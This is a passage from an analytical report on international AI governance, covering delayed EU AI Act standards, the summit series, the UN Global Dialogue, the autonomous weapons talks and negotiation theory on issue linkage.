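| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures; the enquiry reaches its start on 30 October |
| June or July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The law deferring high-risk duties enters into force |
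| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI safety components in regulated products |

The October 2025 measures let a small group of experts finish six delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote. The measures could save months, which would ease one of the problems that Roberts and Ziosi identified, but they made another worse because members who couldn't join the small group lost some of their influence over the text.

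Sources differ slightly on when EN 18286, the first standard, was approved. CEN-CENELEC's announcement gives June 2026, while Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 12 July. The same tracker dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The standard took nearly three years and five months from request to legal effect.

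EN 18286 covers quality management, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. It helps a provider set up procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining a high-risk system. Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that JTC 21 wrote this text itself rather than adapting an ISO/IEC one. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 don't have to start again. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) offers a mapping between their existing management system and the Act's obligations.

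A company that follows EN 18286 gets a clearer way to show that it meets Article 17, but the Act has many other requirements, and the wider set of standards also has to cover areas such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that the standard "changes everything". As with 42001, experts finished a text about procedures first. Risk management is likely to be more contentious, because the Act allows high-risk systems onto the market only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

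The deferral came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the deferral to compliance being more burdensome than expected, partly because standards were late and partly because EU countries were slow to set up their supervisory and assessment arrangements.

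Legislators chose to wait for the standards, but they could have kept the EU AI Act's original date. Companies could have shown in another way that they met the Act's requirements, or the Commission could have written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when the standards bodies are late.

The case for waiting was reasonable. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and without a standard each company has to guess what that means and defend its guess to a regulator. A large company can hire lawyers to do this, but a small one may leave the market. However, waiting also delays protection for job applicants and others whom these systems are used to judge. The deferral also sets a precedent that gives anyone who wants to postpone a duty a reason to let the drafting run late. There is no good evidence that anyone in JTC 21 did so, and many companies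 wanted the standards finished.

The Commission's original draft, from November 2025, tied the duties even more closely to the standards. The duties would have started a few months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case that took too long. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which takes some control of the timetable away from the experts. The duties will begin in December 2027 even if JTC 21 is late again, unless legislators grant another delay.

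The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives the standards bodies more to do. It requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's product laws at the same time. Much of that work will probably fall to people who are already behind schedule.

### Would faster institutions do better?

Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies keep to settled issues and leave new ones to faster institutions. For example, a standard might require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. A government testing institute or an industry consortium would then publish a detailed specification for the test and update it as models change.

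Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first is for governments to let new organisations replace the standards bodies, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force outdid ISO in setting the rules of the internet. But internet companies needed their networks to connect, and AI developers have no comparable reason to agree on limits to harm. The older bodies at least have links to regulators and certifiers, which can put pressure on companies. The second is to speed up the existing bodies. Roberts and Ziosi fear that this would weaken the careful consensus that gives the bodies their reputation, and still leave them slower than a testing institute. JTC 21's emergency measures support their concern about consensus.

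The proposal does well on speed. The network of institutes produced detailed test guidance within months, which no standards committee is likely to match. A traditional body approved F.748.44 in less than a year, but the standard's broad categories leave much of the detailed work on testing to others. EN 18286 is a bigger problem for the proposal. JTC 21 needed more than three years for it, even though quality management is well settled and has had international standards since the 1980s. Giving standards bodies only settled issues won't make them quick, particularly when a law gives every clause financial consequences.

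The proposal works less well for questions of values, because old issues can remain unsettled. American regulators adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, and countries still disagree about what fair hiring is. Methods for reducing bias in systems that sort people are fairly mature, but there is still no agreement on which kind of fairness to aim for. If a standards body passes this choice to a faster institution, fewer people will take part in it, and industry consortia mostly answer to companies. Leaving the pass mark to governments would be safer, even though the test method also affects which models pass.

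A document from a faster institution may also lack legal force. For general-purpose models, the EU has already tried something close to Roberts and Ziosi's proposal. Independent experts worked with the Commission's AI Office to draft a code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025. Companies may use the code to show compliance until a standard exists, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a cited standard would, and they may refuse to sign it, as Meta did. Even so, the code is probably the best evidence for the proposal, because the duties it supports began on schedule in August 2025, while the rules for high-risk systems were delayed to wait for permanent standards.

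The proposal also needs standards bodies and government institutes to work together. Roberts and Ziosi found that two consortia, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, had formal links with SC 42, but that relations between standards bodies and the government institutes appeared weak. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* gives the institutes a central role in keeping several parallel efforts consistent. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and looks for ways each could strengthen the other. NIST's zero drafts are a more practical link because they give a committee a text to start from.

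Someone has to decide when a test is ready to become part of a standard. A committee that takes three years may require a test that its inventors have already abandoned. The committee could avoid this by telling companies to use the latest version of an institute's test. But if a law relies on that standard, a few testers could change what companies in many countries must do by revising the test, without any of those countries having a vote.

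## Why broad negotiations on AI stall

Every country has a seat at the United Nations, including those with no testing institute and nobody to send to a standards committee. In July 2026 UN members met in Geneva for their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and wrote no rules. Such meetings, the AI summits and the talks on autonomous weapons have not all failed in the same way, though critics often call them all stalled.

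### What counts as a stall

A negotiation has stalled when states have a proposed rule in front of them and repeated rounds leave the same point unsettled. Slow progress can look similar from outside, but each round settles something. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, took more than three years but never stalled. States can also finish negotiating a weak text that requires little of anyone. Some forums have no mandate to make rules, so they are not to blame for the lack of a treaty.

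To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether the text became more precise over time, whether it binds anyone, and whether the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, accepted it.

| Case | More precise over time? | Binding? | Did the US and China accept it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Until 2024, then less so | No | Both in 2023 and 2026, only the US in 2024, only China in 2025 | Weak texts, and a stall on risk thresholds |
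| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | No earlier text to compare | No | There was no rule to accept | Not meant to make rules |
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2014–2026 | Yes, with important cuts | No | Both joined the consensus | Stalled on legal force |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Yes | No | China did; the US was not a member | Finished |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes | Yes, for states that ratify it | The US signed; China took no part | Finished, with wide exceptions |

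### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits began with a narrow subject and a small group. They now have a broad subject and a large group.

| Summit | Who accepted the main text | What it contained on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement, without China | A plan to define shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
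| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or Britain | Safety as one priority among several, with no thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US and China | Safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes, with voluntary projects |

The Seoul summit produced the most specific commitments. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Governments said they would work out their own thresholds in time for the Paris summit. They didn't, and the Paris statement left the subject out. This is the clearest case of the summits stalling, because states had agreed on both a task and a deadline.

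The way the summits work made it easy for the agenda to shift away from safety. They have no permanent staff, and each host chooses the theme and starts a new text. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and India called its own the AI Impact Summit, which suggests that safety was not the main priority at either.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address the harder questions of national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would probably have made the United States even less willing.

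The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, but at the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. This didn't contradict the declaration, which placed no duties on anyone. The number of signatories had tripled since Bletchley, but the commitments were vaguer than those made in Seoul.

The summits have still brought real benefits, though not an agreement between states on a limit. The network of testing institutes came out of the Seoul summit, and many of the countries that signed in New Delhi had no say at Bletchley. Summits also give companies a deadline for publishing something.

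### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the UN Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325, after states promised one in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. It is meant to exchange good practice, share national experience and build common approaches, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then write a non-binding summary.

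Turnout was high, though the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs cited 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Even by the higher count, about 30 countries sent nobody, although every government was offered an equal seat.

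The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. According to Tanner and colleagues, she spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Neither had to change position, because they were not discussing a draft.

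In consultations before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with the computers, skills and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

ITU's announcement omits the number of governments that answered and the size of the gap, and governments chose whether to answer. The ranking still makes sense. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. A minister in a country with almost no such computing power may reasonably worry more about being left out of AI than about a model that someone else is building.

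The two priorities also overlap. CADE notes that the summary calls for the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as to use it. A country can't enforce a safety rule if nobody there can test a model, so training testers serves both priorities. The priorities conflict more over money, because rich countries would have to pay for most of the capacity.

UN officials had modest expectations. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reports. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, thought binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. ITU publishes standards, so its officials have some interest in presenting them as the practical alternative. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants saw the first real chance for poorer countries to influence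 AI governance, while others found the talk abstract and the way forward unclear.

None of this is a stall, because states never asked the Dialogue to produce a rule. But they chose that mandate, and it currently provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. As in Fearon's argument about which negotiations start at all, a forum may appear to have little conflict because its members settled the hardest question before it met.

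### The autonomous weapons talks

States at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had a proposed rule to consider. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons or explosive remnants of war. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. They first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, and at their 2021 review conference they couldn't agree to negotiate binding rules.

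In 2023, states gave a group of governmental experts the vaguer task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's members are largely diplomats and officials who speak under instructions, so despite its name it isn't a technical body like a standards committee.

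The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this characterisation leaves key questions open.

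Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. They would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the parts operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third system may strike. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance. The chair told delegates that the new wording means the same as the old but avoids terms they had interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts this. Delegates may have agreed on the wording because each could interpret it differently.

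Russia and the United States also obtained cuts to the final report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report no longer mentions design and development or ethics, and it covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law. References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. Engineers could have turned those four terms into tests most easily, so the report lost some of its most technical content to a political dispute. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considered the report a good enough basis for negotiating one.

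The review conference of November 2026 had to decide whether to open negotiations on a binding instrument, as seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal weakened over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the wording is the most detailed available.

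| When | What the draft mandate asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
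| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". It had also blocked the agenda on Monday, and because of procedural disputes, the conference never reviewed how states carry out the convention.

Since 2023, the experts have moved from working on elements of an instrument to working on an instrument itself, and they may recommend making it a binding protocol. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate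 mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair, because the drafting is advancing slowly, but the question of legal force is no closer to being settled than in 2021, and every member can still veto an answer.

Most states wanted more than this, but the figures for their support measure different things. Anews cites an ICRC count of 163 states behind an October 2026 resolution to negotiate an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 states support binding rules fairly soon. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Campaigners can truthfully cite a large majority, but the highest count is for a resolution that did not specify that the instrument would be legally binding.

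### Two texts that governments finished

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two years after its members asked for one. Experts wrote a draft, government representatives negotiated it, and all 193 members accepted the result. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped negotiate it.

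| Issue | UNESCO recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ethical questions within UNESCO's mandate, with no fixed definition of AI | AI activities that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law; most research and development is exempt |
| Private companies | Guidance for companies, with any regulation left to states | Each state applies the treaty's duties to companies or takes "other appropriate measures" |
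| National security | Little on military use | A state may exempt national security activities if they respect international law; national defence is outside the treaty |
| Legal force | None, though states report on what they have done | Binding on states that ratify |

The hardest issue in the Council of Europe's AI treaty talks was whether to cover companies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover mainly public bodies, according to press reports at the time, while the EU wanted companies included. The compromise lets each state choose how to deal with companies and requires it to declare its choice. A government can therefore join without applying the treaty's detailed duties to its AI industry.

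The treaty may only partly cover a dangerous frontier model that a private company has trained but not yet released. Because the company is a private actor, its government may have chosen "other appropriate measures". The work is also research and development, which the treaty covers only if testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the model is for military use, the treaty doesn't apply. The treaty shows that states can agree on a binding text about AI, but it's weak evidence that they could agree to limit the systems that worry safety researchers most.

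UNESCO's text goes further in places. It advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and states as a general rule that people shouldn't leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. China and Russia both accepted it in 2021. Accepting that rule required Russia to give up nothing, and five years later Russia wouldn't agree even to negotiate on the weapons to which the rule most obviously applies.

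Leaving out military matters helped negotiators finish both texts. CCW negotiators can't make that concession, because military matters are their whole subject.

### Vetoes and reluctant powers

The usual explanation for the Geneva result is the consensus rule. An ISO committee would have recorded Russia's objection in a footnote and proceeded. The consensus rule clearly weakened the mandate, because the majority kept making concessions to win over the last opponents.

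States can still reach agreement by consensus. UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation without a vote. Under the CCW's consensus rule, states agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. A veto matters when a state has a strong reason to use it, and armed forces care far more about drones than they did about blinding lasers.

States can also bypass a veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the General Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same, or negotiate among themselves, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined that ban. Avoiding a veto would probably produce a stronger treaty, but it wouldn't bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.

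The opposition of powerful states therefore seems to be the deeper cause of the stalled negotiations. At the summits and the UN, the United States and China both accept a text when it requires almost nothing. The United States did sign a binding Council of Europe text, but only after the Council let states exempt their companies and armies.

This explanation fits the weapons talks poorly, because Russia held out longest and isn't a leader in frontier AI. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian, lists China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. It also reports that diplomats contrasted Russian obstruction with American delegates' efforts to find a compromise. But Løvold thinks Russia and the United States both got what they wanted. These accounts are compatible, because a state that dislikes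 a proposal doesn't have to block it if another state will. We would learn how far the United States was willing to compromise only if Russia gave way.

The position of some American allies is unclear as well. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding law, but also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. A protocol to the CCW would bind the states that joined it, so the two statements can't both be quite right.

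American reluctance also does not explain why the UN Dialogue produced no rules. Its mandate called for a summary, and that would have been the outcome even if the US president had attended.

### Conflicting agendas

Another explanation is that governments want different things from the same meeting. The Dialogue's four themes ranged from economic opportunity to human rights, and governments ranked help with building capacity above safety. The summits' agendas also widened, and a short declaration that has to cover jobs, energy, culture and development has little room for risk thresholds.

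Even close allies drift like this. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers updated their reporting framework for AI companies. A month later the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their summit in Évian, and Tanner and colleagues found no mention of the framework in them. The leaders did agree on protecting children online, including coordinated measures against AI-generated abuse material. They left the framework out because they had other priorities. Nobody vetoed it, and China wasn't part of the negotiations.

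However, a crowded agenda doesn't have to prevent agreement. UNESCO's recommendation covers eleven policy areas, from health to the environment, and states finished it in two years. The weapons talks have had essentially one subject since 2014 and still stalled. This suggests that breadth isn't the main obstacle to agreement, though it does seem to make the text vague.

The weapons talks also fit poorly with the claim that narrow groups progress while broad ones stall. They had a narrow subject, a group of experts and years to work on the details, but any limit would still bind national armies.

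### Domestic politics

Governments also negotiate with people at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in a 1988 article. Negotiators look for a deal with other states at one level, and at the other each needs the approval of a legislature, a ruling party, industry or the public. Putnam called all the international deals that would get this approval a "win-set", and an agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

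Suppose a scale runs from 0, for no rules on autonomous weapons, to 10, for a complete ban. State A's parliament would approve anything up to 6, and state B's anything from 4 upwards, so the two states can agree on a deal between 4 and 6. If A's parliament lowers its limit to 5, the possible deals lie between 4 and 5, which suits those in A who want weaker rules. If it lowers the limit to 3, no deal is possible. A negotiator with tighter limits at home can therefore get better terms, but if the limits are too tight, the talks fail.

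The American record fits Putnam's explanation fairly well. A treaty in the formal American sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of its 100 members can block one. Other governments know this when an American negotiator asks for exceptions. President Biden's administration signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, and five months later President Trump's administration refused to sign a non-binding summit statement in Paris. The change of president, and of what the president wanted, is a simpler explanation for this difference than Putnam's, because the Senate's rules hadn't changed and a summit statement doesn't need the Senate's consent.

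Delegates in Geneva said quietly that Russia was playing a two-level game. Løvold reports that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. That claim fits Putnam's model of two-level games less well than it seems to, because negotiators in the model face people at home whom they can't overrule, whereas Moscow could have sent new instructions overnight. A delegation that blocks the agenda on the first day also probably has instructions of some kind. The claim looks more like a bargaining tactic, although nobody outside the Russian government can be sure.

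Washington may have had a more ordinary domestic reason for caution. According to Tanner and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. That deadline fell in the same week that the experts in Geneva finished their report. A government rewriting its own rules has reason to avoid international rules that might contradict them, though there is no direct evidence that this affected the American position.

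Putnam's model is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If talks fail, an analyst can always conclude that the win-sets (the agreements each country's domestic groups would accept) were too small. Testing the model would require establishing the win-sets before the talks began, and hardly anyone has done this for AI.

Domestic politics can also make an agreement easier to reach. Putnam developed his argument from the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where governments accepted policies that they would probably have rejected on their own. In each case a group at home already wanted the policy, and the summit gave it the extra influence it needed. Something similar could happen with AI. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues observed that Western publics had negative attitudes to AI, mainly because of jobs. But people who fear for their jobs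 don't necessarily want a treaty on testing frontier models.

### Rival groupings

China and the United States are each building their own group. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. China presents it as a way for countries to build up their own AI, which is close to governments' top priority in the UN consultations. The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU and Germany, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories.

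Neither group has achieved much yet. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that China's organisation had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and offered no clear commitments. China may have done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing models that anyone can download. Several participants also questioned what Pax Silica has to offer without a public plan. Its first funding round is expected to include three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports and customs.

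Timing is the main reason to doubt that these groups caused the stalls. The weapons talks had been stuck for years before either group existed, and governments dropped the Seoul thresholds ten months before Pax Silica began. Joining one of the groups also doesn't keep a country out of wider forums. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to Pax Silica and sits on a commission on AI that ITU launched in July 2026. Neither group writes safety standards, so neither offers states an alternative to standards negotiated more broadly.

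The two groups could still do harm later. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A country that depends on Washington for its models, or on Beijing for help in building its own, may hesitate to support a safety proposal that its supplier dislikes. The groups could then affect a UN vote even if they never discussed safety.

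For now, the participants expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperate on something specific, such as responding jointly to incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or reporting the risks AI poses to the financial system. Both are much smaller steps than a treaty, and neither would require a government to hold back its own developers.

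## How linking issues can make or break a deal

A government that won't restrict its own AI developers for safety alone might do so in return for something else it wants, such as lower tariffs or better chips. Making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another is called linkage. It can make a deal possible, but it can also block one that would have succeeded alone. In 2026 the United States and China discussed AI at the same summits as tariffs and coal, yet they seem to have kept the sale of advanced chips out of their AI talks. Leaving chips out may have made the talks possible or kept them shallow.

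### Three kinds of linkage

In "Why Collaborate?" (1980), Ernst Haas classified linkages by negotiators' reasons for connecting the issues. He had earlier doubted that any task is separate from politics.

In tactical linkage, one side joins unrelated issues to try to gain leverage. A state might refuse to discuss model testing until it gets a lower tariff on toys. In fragmented linkage, the parties share a broad goal but don't know exactly how the issues are related, and they link them mainly to hold a coalition together. The UN's AI Dialogue resembles this, since discussing help for poorer countries alongside safety gives both rich and poor governments a reason to attend. In substantive linkage, the parties link issues because they all know that nobody can manage one without the other. If both sides accept that computing power largely determines which models a developer can train, they have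 a reason to discuss chips in any talks on limiting training.

Haas expected substantive linkage to last longest, because negotiators who believe that two issues belong together won't separate them as soon as the balance of power shifts. But two governments can see the same linkage differently. A Chinese official may argue that chips belong in any serious discussion of AI, while an American official sees that argument as a tactic to loosen export controls.

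### The arithmetic of a linked deal

Suppose state A wants a joint team to test state B's most capable models. A would learn about dangers early, but B's companies would have to reveal some of their secrets. B wants access to A's technology, which would narrow A's lead. The payoffs in this example are invented, and each state accepts a deal only if its own payoff is above zero.

| | A | B | Total |
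|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model testing | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Technology access | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| **Both together** | **+1** | **+3** | **+4** |
| Third issue | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **All three together** | **−1** | **+4** | **+3** |

B rejects testing alone and A rejects technology access alone, but both accept the two together.

Money could also solve the problem. If A paid B 3 for the testing, each would gain 1, and neither would need to bring technology into the deal. Governments can rarely do this, because few voters would want their taxes to go to a rival in exchange for access to its software. In "An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations" (1979), the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett described linkage as a substitute for such payments. Earlier writers had mostly treated linkage as a way for a strong state to extend its leverage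 from one issue to another. Tollison and Willett showed that it can leave both sides better off when one side gains much more on the first issue and the other gains much more on the second.

James Sebenius's "Negotiation Arithmetic" (1983) examines what happens when negotiators add or remove issues or parties. It uses the idea of a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that all the parties prefer to no deal. Adding an issue can create this zone, enlarge it or destroy it.

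Adding the third issue in the table can break the deal. If B's trade ministry asks A to open its market to B's AI services, A would lose 1 from the whole deal, so it would refuse unless B compensated it. B could do so and still benefit, since it would gain 4 and A needs only a little more than 1. But if the original two-issue deal is still available, A will want at least 2 for accepting the extra issue, which is worth only 1 to B, so they do better to drop it. B would compensate A for including it only if B's trade ministry could block any deal that left it out.

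Negotiators can also adjust how much of each benefit they exchange. If A grants only a share s of the technology access, A gets 4 − 3s and B gets −2 + 5s. Both gain as long as s is above 0.4. At three-quarters of full access, each gets 1.75. The total is a little lower than under full access, but the split is even, which matters when the states decide whether to keep their promises.

### Using one issue to enforce another

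Once the deal is running, B could quietly stop showing testers its best models. It would avoid the loss of 2 from testing and still receive technology worth 5. A's natural response is to cut off the technology. This threat is credible because, after B's breach, A is giving up 3 and getting nothing in return. B can make a similar threat, since if A stops sharing its technology, B gains 2 by sending the testers home.

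As before, d is the discount factor and k is the number of periods before the other side discovers a breach. If either breach ends the whole deal for good, B gets 3 per period if it keeps its word, or 5 per period until discovery and nothing afterwards if it cheats. It keeps its word when 3 ≥ 5(1 − dᵏ), or dᵏ ≥ 0.4. A gets 1 per period if it keeps its word, or 4 per period until discovery and nothing afterwards if it cheats, so it keeps its word when dᵏ ≥ 0.75. At a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year, A would cheat unless B could discover the breach within about two years and nine months.

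If A gets three-quarters of the access, its threshold falls to about 0.56 and B's rises to about 0.53. The deal can now hold even if discovery takes nearly five and a half years. The even split gives both states enough reason to stay, whereas A had little under the original terms.

A threat is much less credible when carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. If A's companies earned large profits from selling the technology, A might protest a breach but keep selling. President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan. American farmers disliked losing the sales, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

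It also matters whether a state can take the benefit back. State A can refuse to deliver next year's chips, but it can't easily recover the ones it has already shipped, and it can't take back what State B's engineers have learned. State A could therefore deliver in stages, or rent out computing power that it can switch off.

Linkage can strengthen enforcement even where cooperation on each issue would survive alone. In the restraint game, if each state also gains 1 per period from trade that would end after a breach, the threshold for dᵏ falls from one-half to one-third. But trouble on either issue can then end cooperation on both. If trade and AI talks each have an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, and the failure of either ends the other, each one's chance of surviving falls to 81 per cent.

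### Evidence from farm trade and alliances

Some of the best evidence that linkage works comes from agriculture. Farmers are well organised in most rich countries and have usually kept foreign competition out. In "International Institutions and Issue Linkage" (2004), the political scientist Christina Davis studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm products from 1970 to 1999. In some of these talks, the rules tied farm goods to industrial goods, as in the large trade rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), while other talks covered farm goods alone. In her statistical analysis, both Japan and Europe opened their farm markets more when the rules linked farm and industrial goods.

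Davis explains this through domestic politics. When only beef or rice is at stake, farmers lobby hard and almost nobody lobbies against them. If failing to agree on rice would also deny car makers lower tariffs, the car makers have a reason to lobby too, and trade and foreign ministries get involved in what had been the farm ministry's business. A formal trade round also makes the linkage believable. An American negotiator may be bluffing when she says there will be no deal on machinery without one on wheat, but the claim is harder to dismiss when every government has agreed to settle the subjects together.

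The Uruguay Round of trade talks, from 1986 to 1994, is an example. European governments agreed in 1992 to cut the support price for cereals by nearly a third, and Japan agreed in 1993 to let in some foreign rice after decades of keeping almost all of it out. Europe and Japan both had strong exporters who wanted the round to succeed.

The results don't prove that linkage alone opened the markets, because governments choose what to include in a trade round and may add farm goods when they are already willing to make concessions on them. The United States was also negotiating with its allies, and the dispute was over money. Still, Davis compared linked and unlinked talks over three decades, which is better evidence than a few famous packages that worked.

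"Does Issue Linkage Work?" (Poast, 2012) examines military alliances. Scholars tend to overlook failed negotiations because treaties that combine several issues are easier to find, so linkage can appear more successful than it is. Poast therefore collected both successful and failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945. He found that offers of trade concessions made an agreement substantially more likely. This evidence is closer to national security, but it may not apply to the United States and China, because states negotiating an alliance usually share an enemy, while these two are each other's main rival.

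Davis's explanation could partly apply to AI. American chip makers would like to sell more to China and many Chinese developers would like better chips, so companies in both countries would gain from a deal linking chip sales to safety. But security officials in either country can overrule companies, and there is no body comparable to the GATT to keep the two parts of the deal linked.

### Nixon, Kissinger and the Soviet Union

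The most famous attempt at linkage between rivals had more ambiguous results. In February 1969, President Nixon told his senior officials that a crisis in one place and real cooperation in another couldn't both last for long. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped the Soviet Union would help end the Vietnam War and calm disputes elsewhere in return for arms control and trade.

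The policy ran into difficulty almost at once. The strategic arms talks began in November 1969 even though the Soviets had produced no breakthrough on Vietnam. Many American officials and members of Congress wanted the talks for their own sake, so a threat to withhold them wasn't very convincing. Nixon may also have asked for more than Moscow could deliver, since it armed North Vietnam but didn't command it.

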